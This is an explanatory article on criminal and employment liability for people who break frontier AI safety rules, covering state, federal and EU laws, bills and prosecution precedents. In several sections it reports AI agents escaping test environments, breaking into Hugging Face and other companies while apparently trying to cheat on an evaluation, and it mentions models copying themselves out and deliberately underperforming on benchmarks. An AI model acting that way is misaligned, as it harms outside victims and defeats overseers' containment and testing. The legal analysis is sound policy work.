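# Criminal liability and employment bans for people who recklessly break AI safety rules

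## What does it mean to hold a person criminally liable for breaking an AI safety rule?

Holding an individual criminally liable for breaking an AI safety rule means that the state can prosecute them and, if they are convicted, fine or imprison them. A safety rule is a binding duty covering how someone trains, tests, secures, reports on or releases a frontier model, which is one of the most capable AI systems. The rule may come from a statute, a regulator, a permit or a court order. Companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers.

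The best-known AI safety rules already in force in the United States are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but no prison term and no power to bar anyone from the industry. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, certain company decision-makers and "unaffiliated individuals" who recklessly violate the act could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill was still in committee at the time of that article.

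### Damages, penalties and convictions

The law can respond to a violation with damages, a regulatory penalty or a criminal conviction. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) with reduced safeguards when the agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident raised the possibility of all three responses. Slabe (2026) describes the aftermath in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*.

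Hugging Face could have tried to sue for damages. In a damages claim, the victim brings the case, has to show that its account is more likely true than not, and receives money for its loss if it wins. Instead of suing, Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the harm, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. A damages claim requires a victim who is willing to go to court, and when a developer skips a safety test without hurting anyone, there may be no victim.

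A regulatory penalty does not depend on the victim, because a public authority brings the case. The standard is usually the same "more likely than not" test, and the money goes to the state. Authorities can often also demand records or order changes. Alabama, for example, subpoenaed OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection laws after the Hugging Face breach. Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A statute can also provide both civil routes. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, would allow private lawsuits, including class actions, and let an Attorney General seek civil penalties.

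To convict someone, a prosecutor must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, a much heavier burden than in a civil case. A conviction also has heavier consequences: a criminal record, a fine and, for a human defendant, possibly prison. Slabe argues for using criminal law because damages only move money between two parties, while a conviction publicly marks the conduct as wrong. A conviction can also support court orders to withdraw a model or put a company on probation. He thinks no existing offence squarely fits what the AI agents did, because an AI system is not a legal person and the usual doctrines require a human with a guilty mind.

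Slabe proposes a new offence for companies. To send an individual to prison, a prosecutor must also connect the violation to something that person did or failed to do.

### What the rules require

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The central duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework, in which the developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks. The statute defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack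 without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, contains closely matching language (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

Testing is the most familiar duty. Under SB 53, a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how it uses outside evaluators, but the developer largely chooses the tests. The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, is more specific. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the Code for laboratory staff. Evaluators should have suitable access to the model, including versions with minimal guardrails where these exist, and the Code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to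 lawmakers* reports that Anthropic has since proposed a federal bill that would require developers to test their models, publish findings and admit independent evaluators.

Developers must also secure their model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without its developer's permission. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it stops unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". Signatories of the EU Code must also defend against insider threats, which under the Code include a model that copies itself out of the developer's systems.

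California's SB 53 also requires critical safety incidents to be reported within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU Code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These duties have large gaps. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face breach. Part of the reason is that SB 53's loss-of-control category covers only incidents that cause death or bodily injury.

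Finally, SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers are also forbidden from making such statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Oddly, under this system a company writes much of the rule it can later break. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was over whether the model had enough autonomy to trigger extra measures, and whether the relevant text was ambiguous. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law sets a low floor, requiring a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it. That may be tolerable when the worst outcome is a company fine. But if people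 could go to prison, the accused could use a vague sentence in the plan as a defence, and companies would have a reason to write vaguer plans.

### The act and the state of mind

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, explains that a crime generally requires a wrongful act and a culpable mental state, or *mens rea*. Breaking a safety rule can itself be the wrongful act. Drunk driving is a crime even if the driver hits no one, and a legislature could likewise make it a crime to release an untested model. This matters for AI because the law could then apply before a catastrophe happens.

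Failing to act can sometimes count as the act that a crime requires. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the *Model Penal Code* in 1962 as a template for criminal statutes, and many US states have borrowed from it. Under the Code, an omission is criminal only if the statute defining the offence expressly says so or some other law imposes a duty to act. SB 53 places the duty to report incidents on the developer. A company's failure to report doesn't necessarily mean that any particular employee had a legal duty to do so, so a criminal version of the rule would need to specify who was responsible for reporting.

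The Code has four mental states, and they run from most to least culpable, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains. Strict liability sits below all of them. Suppose that the prohibited event is an unauthorised leak of model weights:

- Purpose: the person wants the result. An engineer copies the weights out so that a rival company can have them.
- Knowledge: the person is aware of the relevant fact, or practically certain of the result. An engineer puts the weights on an open server for convenience, well aware that strangers will download them.
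- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A security manager reads a warning that the access controls are failing and leaves them alone until after the launch.
- Negligence: the person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The manager never opens the warning.
- Strict liability: the prosecution need not prove any mental state. The weights got out, and that is enough, however careful the manager was.

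A reckless manager and a negligent one may differ only in that the reckless one read the email warning of the risk. A manager who leaves the email unread because she suspects what it contains may face more serious liability, since courts can treat deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge. The full test of recklessness has other parts, including a judgement about how far the person's conduct fell below that of a law-abiding person.

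Under the Code, proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so an offence of reckless release would also cover someone who released a model knowing that it was untested. Where a statute names no mental state, the Code sets recklessness as the minimum. Many American statutes outside the Code require more than recklessness. Just Security notes that most ordinary criminal statutes require knowledge of the facts, and that some regulatory ones, such as export controls, require wilfulness, which usually means knowing that the conduct is unlawful.

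Strict liability is easier to justify in civil law than in criminal law. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make developers that openly release their model weights strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, but the remedy is money. Slabe observes that the US Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to public welfare and regulatory offences with modest penalties. A 20-year sentence without proof of fault would conflict sharply with that tradition.

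### Four kinds of people

Suppose a developer's safety framework forbids releasing any model before its tests for dangerous capabilities are complete. At least four kinds of people could be involved in breaking this rule.

Suppose an executive who sets the policy knows that the tests need another two weeks, but orders the release for Monday because a competitor is about to launch. She could prevent the violation, but she may never touch the system, and the only evidence of what she knew may be a few messages and someone's memory of a meeting.

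An employee carries out the policy by marking the tests as complete because his manager told him to, and then starting the release. His act is easy to prove, but he may have had little power to refuse and may have seen only part of the risk.

Another employee defies the company by copying the weights to a drive at home, although it told her to keep them on a secure system. The company is partly a victim, though it may also have been careless about security. But an employee can defy her employer without breaking a safety rule. SB 53, for example, protects an employee with risk-management duties who reports a serious danger to the Attorney General, even if her company objects.

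Rules that bind only developers can fail to cover someone outside the frontier developers who finds a model's leaked weights online, strips out the safeguards and runs the model for himself. SB 53's penalty section, for instance, names only large frontier developers.

The first two are the hardest to tell apart when assigning blame, and there is a real danger that prosecutors will charge whoever was nearest the controls. Just Security recounts a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors saw no basis for charging the car company or its engineers, but they charged the backup driver, whose attention had been on a streaming device. Her own failing was plain, so the case doesn't prove that she was a scapegoat, but it illustrates how much easier it is to build a case against an operator than against the system's designers.

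### Why a company fine may not be enough

A fine on a company affects individuals only indirectly, if at all. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company it covers, although penalties for several violations could add up. Legislators can set higher penalties. Biometric Update describes a 2025 federal bill that would penalise developers at least $1 million per day, or $365 million over a year, for refusing to take part in a federal evaluation programme or deploying a model without complying.

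Even if the company faces a large fine, the executive in the example still has a reason to risk the early release. If it succeeds, she may gain money, status and a lead over the competitor. If it fails, the company pays the fine, possibly after she has left, and its shareholders bear the loss. Criminal liability differs because she would have to serve any prison sentence herself.

Slabe argues, however, that a corporate conviction does affect the people behind the company, through the shareholders' capital and the officers' careers and reputations. After a large penalty, a board can also cut bonuses or dismiss the people responsible. Company fines can therefore influence individuals when the company holds them to account, but that depends on its owners and managers, some of whom may have approved the violation. The connection is weaker still for an employee who defies the company, and when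 the offender is an outsider, there is no company to fine.

An employment ban is a legal order that bars a named person from specified work, for a fixed term or for life. It goes further than dismissal, because a dismissed engineer can join a competitor the following week. It also fills a gap left by penalties that close companies down. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, threatens violating entities with a "corporate death penalty", but dissolving a company would not by itself stop its staff from doing the same thing at another one.

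Prison and employment bans overlap in their effects, since a prisoner can't run a laboratory and the threat of losing a lucrative career deters some people. But their main purposes differ. Judges impose prison sentences chiefly to punish past conduct and deter others, and generally only after a criminal conviction. A ban is meant to keep a person away from dangerous work in future, so the authority deciding on it can consider whether that person is fit to do the work. Depending on the statute, a regulator may be able to impose a ban on the civil standard of proof, and for carelessness that isn't a crime. Bans do much less to stop an outsider who can run the model without a job at a frontier developer.

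## What can individuals be prosecuted for under the law as it stands?

None of the frontier AI laws passed by California, New York, Illinois and the European Union makes it a crime for an individual to break a safety rule. These laws rely on civil or administrative penalties, which fall almost entirely on companies. To charge an executive or an engineer, a prosecutor would have to use more general offences, such as lying to a government agency, hacking or manslaughter. An employee who steals model weights can also be charged under trade-secret or export-control law.

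### Penalties in the frontier AI laws

| Law | Who is liable | Maximum penalty | Can an individual be punished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation | No prison term; no penalty for employees |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | No prison term; a small registration penalty could in theory reach an individual |
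| Illinois SB 315 (first duties from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | As in New York |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only an individual who is personally the provider, and only by a fine |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Other companies and people who supply or use AI systems | 7% of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million for banned practices | By a fine; member states may add penalties |

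AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the Californian statute, applies the penalty only to large developers. They owe it if they break a publication, honesty or reporting duty or depart from their own safety frameworks. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but a developer with $400 million in revenue, for example, could hide an incident from the state without owing SB 53's penalty.

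New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was stricter before it was amended. The governor signed it in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) also removed two provisions that would have mattered for individuals. The earlier text, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. A legislature could fairly easily have turned that prohibition into a recklessness offence, and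 the designated staff would have been obvious people to investigate.

The amended act has one penalty that could, as worded, apply to an individual. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, and "any person" who operates a large frontier model without one can owe $1,000 a day. The act defines "person" to include an individual, but the filing duty belongs to companies with revenue above $500 million, so an engineer seems unlikely to have to pay. The engrossed version of Illinois's SB 315 has the same $1,000 penalty.

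Illinois also requires an annual independent audit from 2028. The auditor must assess how the developer designates and empowers the senior people responsible for compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). They face no personal penalty under the act, but the audit would give prosecutors a record of who was in charge if they later investigated a crime under another law. In all three states, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, though California lets covered employees sue over retaliation, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm.

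The European fines are much larger. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million. The Commission has had this power since August 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI rules, finds that the European regime also covers more models, risks and harms than any US state law. A provider can be an individual or a company, but Article 101 does not let the Commission fine a provider's employees. Article 99 leaves most other enforcement to the member states, which can create their own criminal offences.

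### Italy's unfinished offence

Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since October 2025, made it a crime to unlawfully distribute deepfakes, punishable by one to five years in prison. A person commits the offence by sharing a falsified image, video or voice without the consent of the person it imitates, if the material could pass as genuine and causes unjust harm. Because the offence lies in distribution, a developer doesn't commit it merely by building a tool that makes deepfakes.

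Article 24 of the same law is much closer to an AI safety offence. It authorises the government to create crimes for failing to adopt or update safety measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI systems. The failure would have to create a concrete danger to life, public safety or the security of the state, but not actual harm. The crimes could cover negligence as well as intent. The article also instructs the government to clarify when individuals are responsible, taking into account how much control they really had over the system.

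The Italian parliament gave the government twelve months, until October 2026, to issue a decree making it an offence to create a danger by omitting safety measures. Until the government does so, prosecutors cannot charge anyone with this offence. A decree on those terms would go well beyond the American state laws, because an engineer who carelessly skipped a safety measure could be prosecuted for the danger even if no harm resulted.

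### Lying to the authorities

In the United States, people at frontier developers face the clearest criminal risk when they are dishonest about a safety failure. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within federal jurisdiction, usually punishable by up to five years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to show that the lie caused harm.

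That offence doesn't normally cover reports to a state agency, such as the incident reports required under SB 53. But frontier developers increasingly deal with federal officials too. CSIS describes agreements under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, evaluates models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Participation is voluntary, but a manager who knowingly gave the Center falsified test results could still face prosecution under section 1001. California can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of its own, and a false report under that federal rule could then be a federal crime.

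Obstruction covers people who hide or destroy evidence. Federal law punishes corruptly obstructing an agency proceeding with up to five years in prison, and destroying or falsifying records to impede a federal investigation with up to 20 years. The most useful precedent is the case of Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief. In 2016, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Uber over an earlier breach, hackers took data on tens of millions of its users, and Sullivan concealed the new breach. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the Commission and of concealing a felony, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation.

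Sullivan's crime was concealment, and prosecutors didn't have to prove that he had been careless about security. Similarly, an AI executive might commit no crime by allowing a model to escape or its weights to be stolen, but then commit one by misleading investigators.

### The 2026 intrusions

The incidents of 2026 are a harder test for the law, because AI agents did things that would plainly be crimes if a person had done them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also entered at least one other company's systems, and Slabe reports that they were trying to cheat on OpenAI's test. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found that around 700 agents took part. Anthropic then reviewed its own evaluations and disclosed three intrusions it had missed. They came from test environments that had been left unsealed because of a misunderstanding. Meta made a similar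 disclosure in August. Les Leopold writes in an opinion article for Common Dreams, a progressive news site, that Google admitted its Gemini system had broken into three companies.

The obvious statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. Leopold gives its penalties as one to 20 years in prison. The act's broadest offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and obtaining information from a protected computer.

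An AI agent can't be a defendant, so a prosecutor has to find a human who is responsible for the access. Federal law treats someone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had performed it themselves, so an engineer who orders an agent to break into a hospital's network can be guilty of hacking. This rule is difficult to apply to the July attack on Hugging Face because, according to the published accounts, no one at OpenAI told the agents to carry it out.

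**Intentional access.** Someone at OpenAI intentionally started the evaluation, but that is different from intending to enter another company's systems. Proof that a manager had consciously ignored a serious risk of escape wouldn't be enough. One CFAA offence covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage, but recklessness there applies only to the damage. The access must still be intentional, which prosecutors would struggle to prove.

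Proof of deliberate ignorance may not establish intent, because it can substitute only for proof of knowledge. Someone can know that agents might escape without intending them to attack any company.

Authorisation has to come from the computer's owner. OpenAI could authorise attacks on its own test machines but not on Hugging Face, so the access to Hugging Face was unauthorised. The defendant's beliefs still matter, however. A tester who thought every target was part of a sealed exercise would have a good argument that she never intended unauthorised access. The misunderstanding behind Anthropic's intrusions could support this defence, although a prosecutor would ask who misunderstood what and whether anyone had raised doubts.

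The same element limits the CFAA's use against employees who defy their company. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. An employee who is allowed to run a model and uses it for a prohibited experiment may break company policy, and perhaps a safety rule, without committing this crime.

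The CFAA's requirements that the computer be protected and that information be obtained should be easy to prove. The Act covers computers used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which includes most corporate and public systems. An agent that enters a company's servers to look for help with a test will usually obtain some information.

On what the companies and investigators have published, the case against an individual therefore fails mainly for lack of evidence of intent. Internal messages could change that. If they showed that an employee noticed agents had entered an outside system and that she deliberately kept the run going to see what they would do, a prosecutor could argue that she wilfully caused the later access.

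Under both American and English law, charging the company still requires a human with a guilty mind. Slabe explains that American law holds a corporation responsible for what employees do within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit, while English law requires a senior manager acting within their authority. Mihailis Diamantis, a legal scholar, has proposed treating an AI system's conduct as the conduct of the firm that controls it and benefits from it, and inferring the firm's mental state from patterns of harmful conduct. Courts or Congress would have to adopt that approach first, and it would make the company liable without making any particular employee guilty.

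### The case for using existing law

Leopold thinks prosecutors should bring cases anyway. He argues that the country already has laws against unauthorised access and that someone should test in federal court who is responsible when a program breaks them. He expects that one serious prosecution would change the industry's behaviour almost immediately. He also wants legislators to amend the law wherever it lets companies and executives escape responsibility by delegating illegal acts to machines.

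Prosecutors rarely have a confession, but they can prove intent from circumstances. If a company removes safeguards, trains agents to attack computers and ignores repeated escapes, a jury may not believe every claim that it was surprised by what happened. An investigation could also find facts that the company's own report leaves out. A developer that wants an attack and uses an "autonomous" agent as cover can already be charged, because a person who deliberately uses a tool to commit a crime is responsible for the crime.

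But Leopold's argument doesn't establish intent in a true accident, a gap he himself calls a "potential loophole". If prosecutors stretched "intentionally" to cover poor containment, they would also set a precedent for prosecuting ordinary security researchers whose software reaches the wrong machine. The better reading is that existing law covers deliberate misuse of agents, and perhaps some cases of knowingly letting an attack continue, but not reckless evaluations that go wrong.

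### Why AB 316 doesn't close the gap

Under California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't use the defense that the system caused the harm autonomously, but this rule applies only in civil cases. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill before it passed, compares this defense with Air Canada's attempt to avoid responsibility for a chatbot that had promised a customer a nonexistent discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

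The trade group TechNet complained that AB 316 risked imposing strict liability for any harm associated with AI. The committee disagreed, because claimants would still have to establish a basis for liability. It said the bill would remove a theoretical defence that no one appeared to have used in California and that would probably have failed. Leopold notes that the enacted law also lets defendants argue about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault.

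AB 316 applies only to a "civil action", so it has no effect on a prosecution, and extending it to criminal cases would be difficult. Without AB 316, a defendant in a lawsuit could use an AI's autonomy to excuse harm that she would otherwise have to pay for. In a CFAA prosecution, an engineer who says that the agents acted on their own is denying that she intended the access. Intent is part of the crime, and the US Constitution requires the prosecution to prove every part beyond reasonable doubt. A legislature could create a new offence that doesn't require intent, but if it kept the requirement, it couldn't prevent the engineer from disputing her intent.

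### Crimes committed by users

When a customer intentionally uses a model to commit a crime, the customer is guilty, and someone at the developer may be too if they helped. Just Security explains that aiding and abetting generally requires an affirmative act done with the purpose of making the crime succeed. Knowing that some customers are criminals usually isn't enough.

In the United States, two officers of Backpage, a website that carried prostitution advertisements, pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three more. Backpage's staff had edited the advertisements to hide what they were selling and coached customers on how to get past moderation. The charges concerned facilitating prostitution and required an intent similar to that for aiding and abetting.

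FedEx shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies, giving them the same delivery service as its other customers. Prosecutors alleged that the authorities had repeatedly warned the company. The government dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove intent.

A manager at an AI developer who offers a general-purpose model to everyone looks more like FedEx, even if she knows that fraudsters use it. She would look more like Backpage if her team adjusted the model for a fraud ring and showed its members how to avoid the company's monitoring. Weak safeguards alone would rarely make her an accomplice, even if she was reckless in allowing them.

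### Deaths and catastrophes

Recklessness matters much more when someone dies. Slabe describes the damage from the 2026 intrusions as contained, but a similar attack on a hospital network could kill patients. Homicide offences don't require an intention to kill. In California, for example, involuntary manslaughter carries up to four years in prison and can rest on criminal negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. Slabe, who worked on workplace manslaughter offences in Australia, says those offences expose company officers to up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a death at work.

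Prosecutors have tried to apply this kind of law to a dangerous product. Just Security recounts how Indiana charged the Ford Motor Company, rather than individual executives, with reckless homicide after three people died in a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto. The prosecution argued that executives had known about a design flaw and disregarded the danger to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. Although the case established that a manufacturer could stand trial for such a crime, it gave prosecutors little reason to expect an easy conviction.

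The prosecution of Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs killed a neighbour, is a better precedent for charging an individual. Knoller kept two powerful dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. People repeatedly warned her about them, and there were about 30 incidents in which the dogs were out of control or threatened people or other animals. She admitted that she wasn't strong enough to control them, but she kept walking them without muzzles. The jury convicted her of second-degree murder as well as manslaughter. In a later appeal, the California Supreme Court held that the kind of malice required for that murder charge can rest on awareness that one's conduct endangers another person's life.

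The comparison with AI agents is imperfect, because almost everyone understands how a dog can kill a person, while the path from a failed evaluation to a death may be long and unusual. The defendant must also have personally known about the danger, though ignorance is harder to claim after the 2026 disclosures. An executive who has read about several escapes, is specifically warned about her own company's agents and proceeds without stronger containment is in a much worse legal position than someone who ran the same test a year earlier.

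Some states also make it a crime to risk a catastrophe, even if none occurs. The Model Penal Code makes it a crime to recklessly cause a catastrophe by fire, flood, poison gas or any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage, and a lesser crime to recklessly risk one. In Pennsylvania's version, recklessly risking a catastrophe is a felony with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. This offence may be the strongest answer to the claim that existing law doesn't cover reckless AI development. But the drafters were thinking of physical disasters, and courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. A prosecutor would have to persuade a judge that releasing or testing a model counts as a means of causing catastrophe, as using explosives or poison gas does.

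### Investigations in 2026

Slabe reports that Alabama issued OpenAI a consumer-protection subpoena, dated 24 August 2026, after 15 states demanded records and tighter controls. Such a subpoena requires a company to produce information but doesn't accuse any employee of a crime.

French prosecutors have opened a criminal investigation that involves an AI company, but the suspected offences concern illegal content and data, not breaches of frontier safety rules. In February 2026, the Paris prosecutor's office announced a search of the French offices of X, the social network that belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. The investigation covers, among other things, sexual deepfakes that people made with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April, but such a summons isn't a charge.

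## Which proposed laws would imprison people for AI safety violations?

Three American proposals would send people to prison for breaking AI safety rules, and none has become law. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wrote a model bill in 2024 with sentences of up to 25 years. In September 2026, Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend federal hacking law to people who build or run AI agents.

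A reckless violation could lead to at most a year in prison under the 2024 model bill, but could lead to 20 years under the Sanders-Casar bill. The Hawley-Murphy bill, as reported, could punish some developers who weren't reckless.

### The permit crimes in the 2024 model bill

The Center for AI Policy's Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act would have created a federal agency to license the riskiest AI work. The Center's *Release* (2024) lists civil and criminal liability among the bill's key provisions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, went through the bill section by section in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* (2024).

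The crimes in section 15 depend on the permit system. A system trained with at least 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of SB 53's threshold, would start out as "medium-concern". Its developer would have to register the training plan and test the system every month. If the system scored 80% on any of the listed benchmarks, it would become "high-concern", and the developer would have to stop training and report the result. Systems at or very near the frontier would also be high-concern. Developers of high-concern systems would need separate permits for the hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment, and would have to apply again after any substantial change.

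On Mowshowitz's reading, the bill made five kinds of conduct felonies, with sentences of 10 to 25 years:

- ignoring an emergency order and failing to take steps within one's power to comply
- training a system after the agency has refused a permit
- knowingly violating the conditions of a permit
- knowingly making false statements in an application
- fraudulently claiming an intention to take safety precautions

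In the offence about permit conditions, "knowingly" applies to the violation itself. The executive in the earlier example, who orders a release on Monday although the tests need another two weeks, would be guilty of a felony if the permit required those tests and she knew they were unfinished. She wouldn't be guilty of it if a subordinate had falsely told her that they were finished.

The emergency offence could apply to much more junior employees, because it depends on which steps are within a person's power. The President could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and then suspend permits, seize model weights or halt frontier development. An engineer who can shut down a training run could be covered, whatever her job title.

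Mowshowitz guessed that the sentences were not too harsh, since nobody would fear prison unless they deserved it. He agreed that an engineer who ignored permit conditions often wouldn't deserve ten years, and hoped prosecutors would pursue people higher up the chain of command instead. This relies heavily on prosecutors' discretion, because the sentencing range starts at ten years.

### Recklessness, and the developer who never applies

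The bill's misdemeanours carried six months to a year in prison, plus fines. They covered using or improving a frontier model without a permit, knowingly submitting an incomplete or misleading application, and deliberately sabotaging a benchmark score to escape scrutiny. Failing to meet a requirement because of recklessness about it was also a misdemeanour.

People could have gone to jail for up to a year for recklessly breaking the rules. Mowshowitz writes that they would go to jail only for knowingly breaking the rules or openly defying them, but that is true only of the felonies. The reckless offence required both recklessness and an actual breach of a requirement. Suppose a manager read a warning that access controls were failing and left them alone until after the launch. If the permit required working controls and they then failed, she would have committed the offence, even if nobody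 stole the weights. If the controls held up by luck, she would have met the requirement and committed no crime.

A manager who knew that she was violating a permit condition would face at least ten years in prison, while one who only suspected it would face at most one. This would give managers a strong reason not to find out whether they were in violation. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors would then have to prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

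Mowshowitz was more worried that the penalties would discourage developers from applying for permits. Training a model after being refused a permit would be a felony, while training one without ever applying would be a misdemeanour. A developer who expects a refusal is therefore better off not applying, and the agency would never hear about the projects it most needs to see.

One reason to treat them differently is that a person who was refused a permit has been told to stop, while a person who never applied may not have realised that the system needed one. But this excuses only people who honestly didn't know. The obvious fix is to make it a felony to knowingly train a high-concern system without a permit, and to keep the misdemeanour for people who were reckless about whether they needed one. Mowshowitz comes close to this position. He sees no reason to go easy on someone who knowingly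 improves a frontier model without a permit, although merely using such a model seems different to him.

The benchmark offence has a similar flaw. An engineer could intentionally train a medium-concern system to underperform on its monthly tests, so that it never reaches 80% and never needs a permit, and still face a year at most. Mowshowitz thinks this must be a felony, because it amounts to lying on an application or worse. Jules Robins, the only person who took up his request to read the bill, also found some punishments light for violations that could be pivotal.

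### Rules that an agency can change

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, called the bill "the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had read in his career. He objected most to the agency's power to make rules. Whether a person was guilty of a crime punishable by prison would often depend on those rules.

Certain new federal rules normally can't take effect for 60 days while Congress reviews them. The bill would have let the agency skip the wait when delay would increase a major security risk. Courts could have set aside a stricter definition or scoring rule only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so posed no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. A commenter on Mowshowitz's article called this a one-way ratchet, since the agency could tighten its rules freely but had to make findings before loosening them.

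Mowshowitz defended the power to act quickly. But he wanted to delete a clause that would let the agency bring back a rule Congress had rejected, as long as the agency changed a threshold or consequence by 20%.

Chilson's objection is stronger against the misdemeanours than against the felonies, because a company that knowingly violates its permit conditions has already received them in writing, while someone who builds on a model may not know that the agency changed a threshold the week before. The bill's exemption for existing systems would have protected some of these people, but not someone halfway through a new project.

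Chilson also attacked the bill in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine. Green-Lowe (2024), the Center's executive director, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the bill explicitly exempted benign systems such as weather models. He also wrote that open-source projects would pay no application fees, and that the emergency powers would lapse after two months without the President's approval, not after six as Chilson had claimed. "Exempted" may be a slight overstatement, because by Mowshowitz's account the developer of a weather model would still have to file a fast-track form of less than two pages. Green-Lowe's letter addresses the bill's scope and does not defend its prison terms.

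### The 2025 version, and whether either version bans people

The Center for AI Policy revised its bill in April 2025. Under the 2024 version, panels of three agency judges would have scored each permit application with help from private technical evaluators. The new version bases permits on independent private audits, according to the Center's *Model Legislation* (2025).

The offence of lying in an application might not cover a developer who deceives an auditor. The auditor would pass on the false result in good faith, so the developer may never say anything false to the agency. To catch that developer, the offence would have to cover statements to auditors as well.

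The Center for AI Policy's description of the 2025 version lists civil liability reform but doesn't mention criminal penalties. That is weak evidence that the Center dropped them, since it has described the 2024 bill, which included felonies, with almost the same list. The Center called its 2025 proposals "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to protect humanity. It also told congressional offices that they could take only part of the proposals, so a legislator could adopt the permits and leave out any prison sentences.

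As the Center and Mowshowitz describe them, neither version would bar an offender from working in AI. The 2024 bill's employment restrictions applied to regulators. Nobody could take a senior post at the agency within three years of working at a frontier developer, and senior officials couldn't lobby for three years after leaving.

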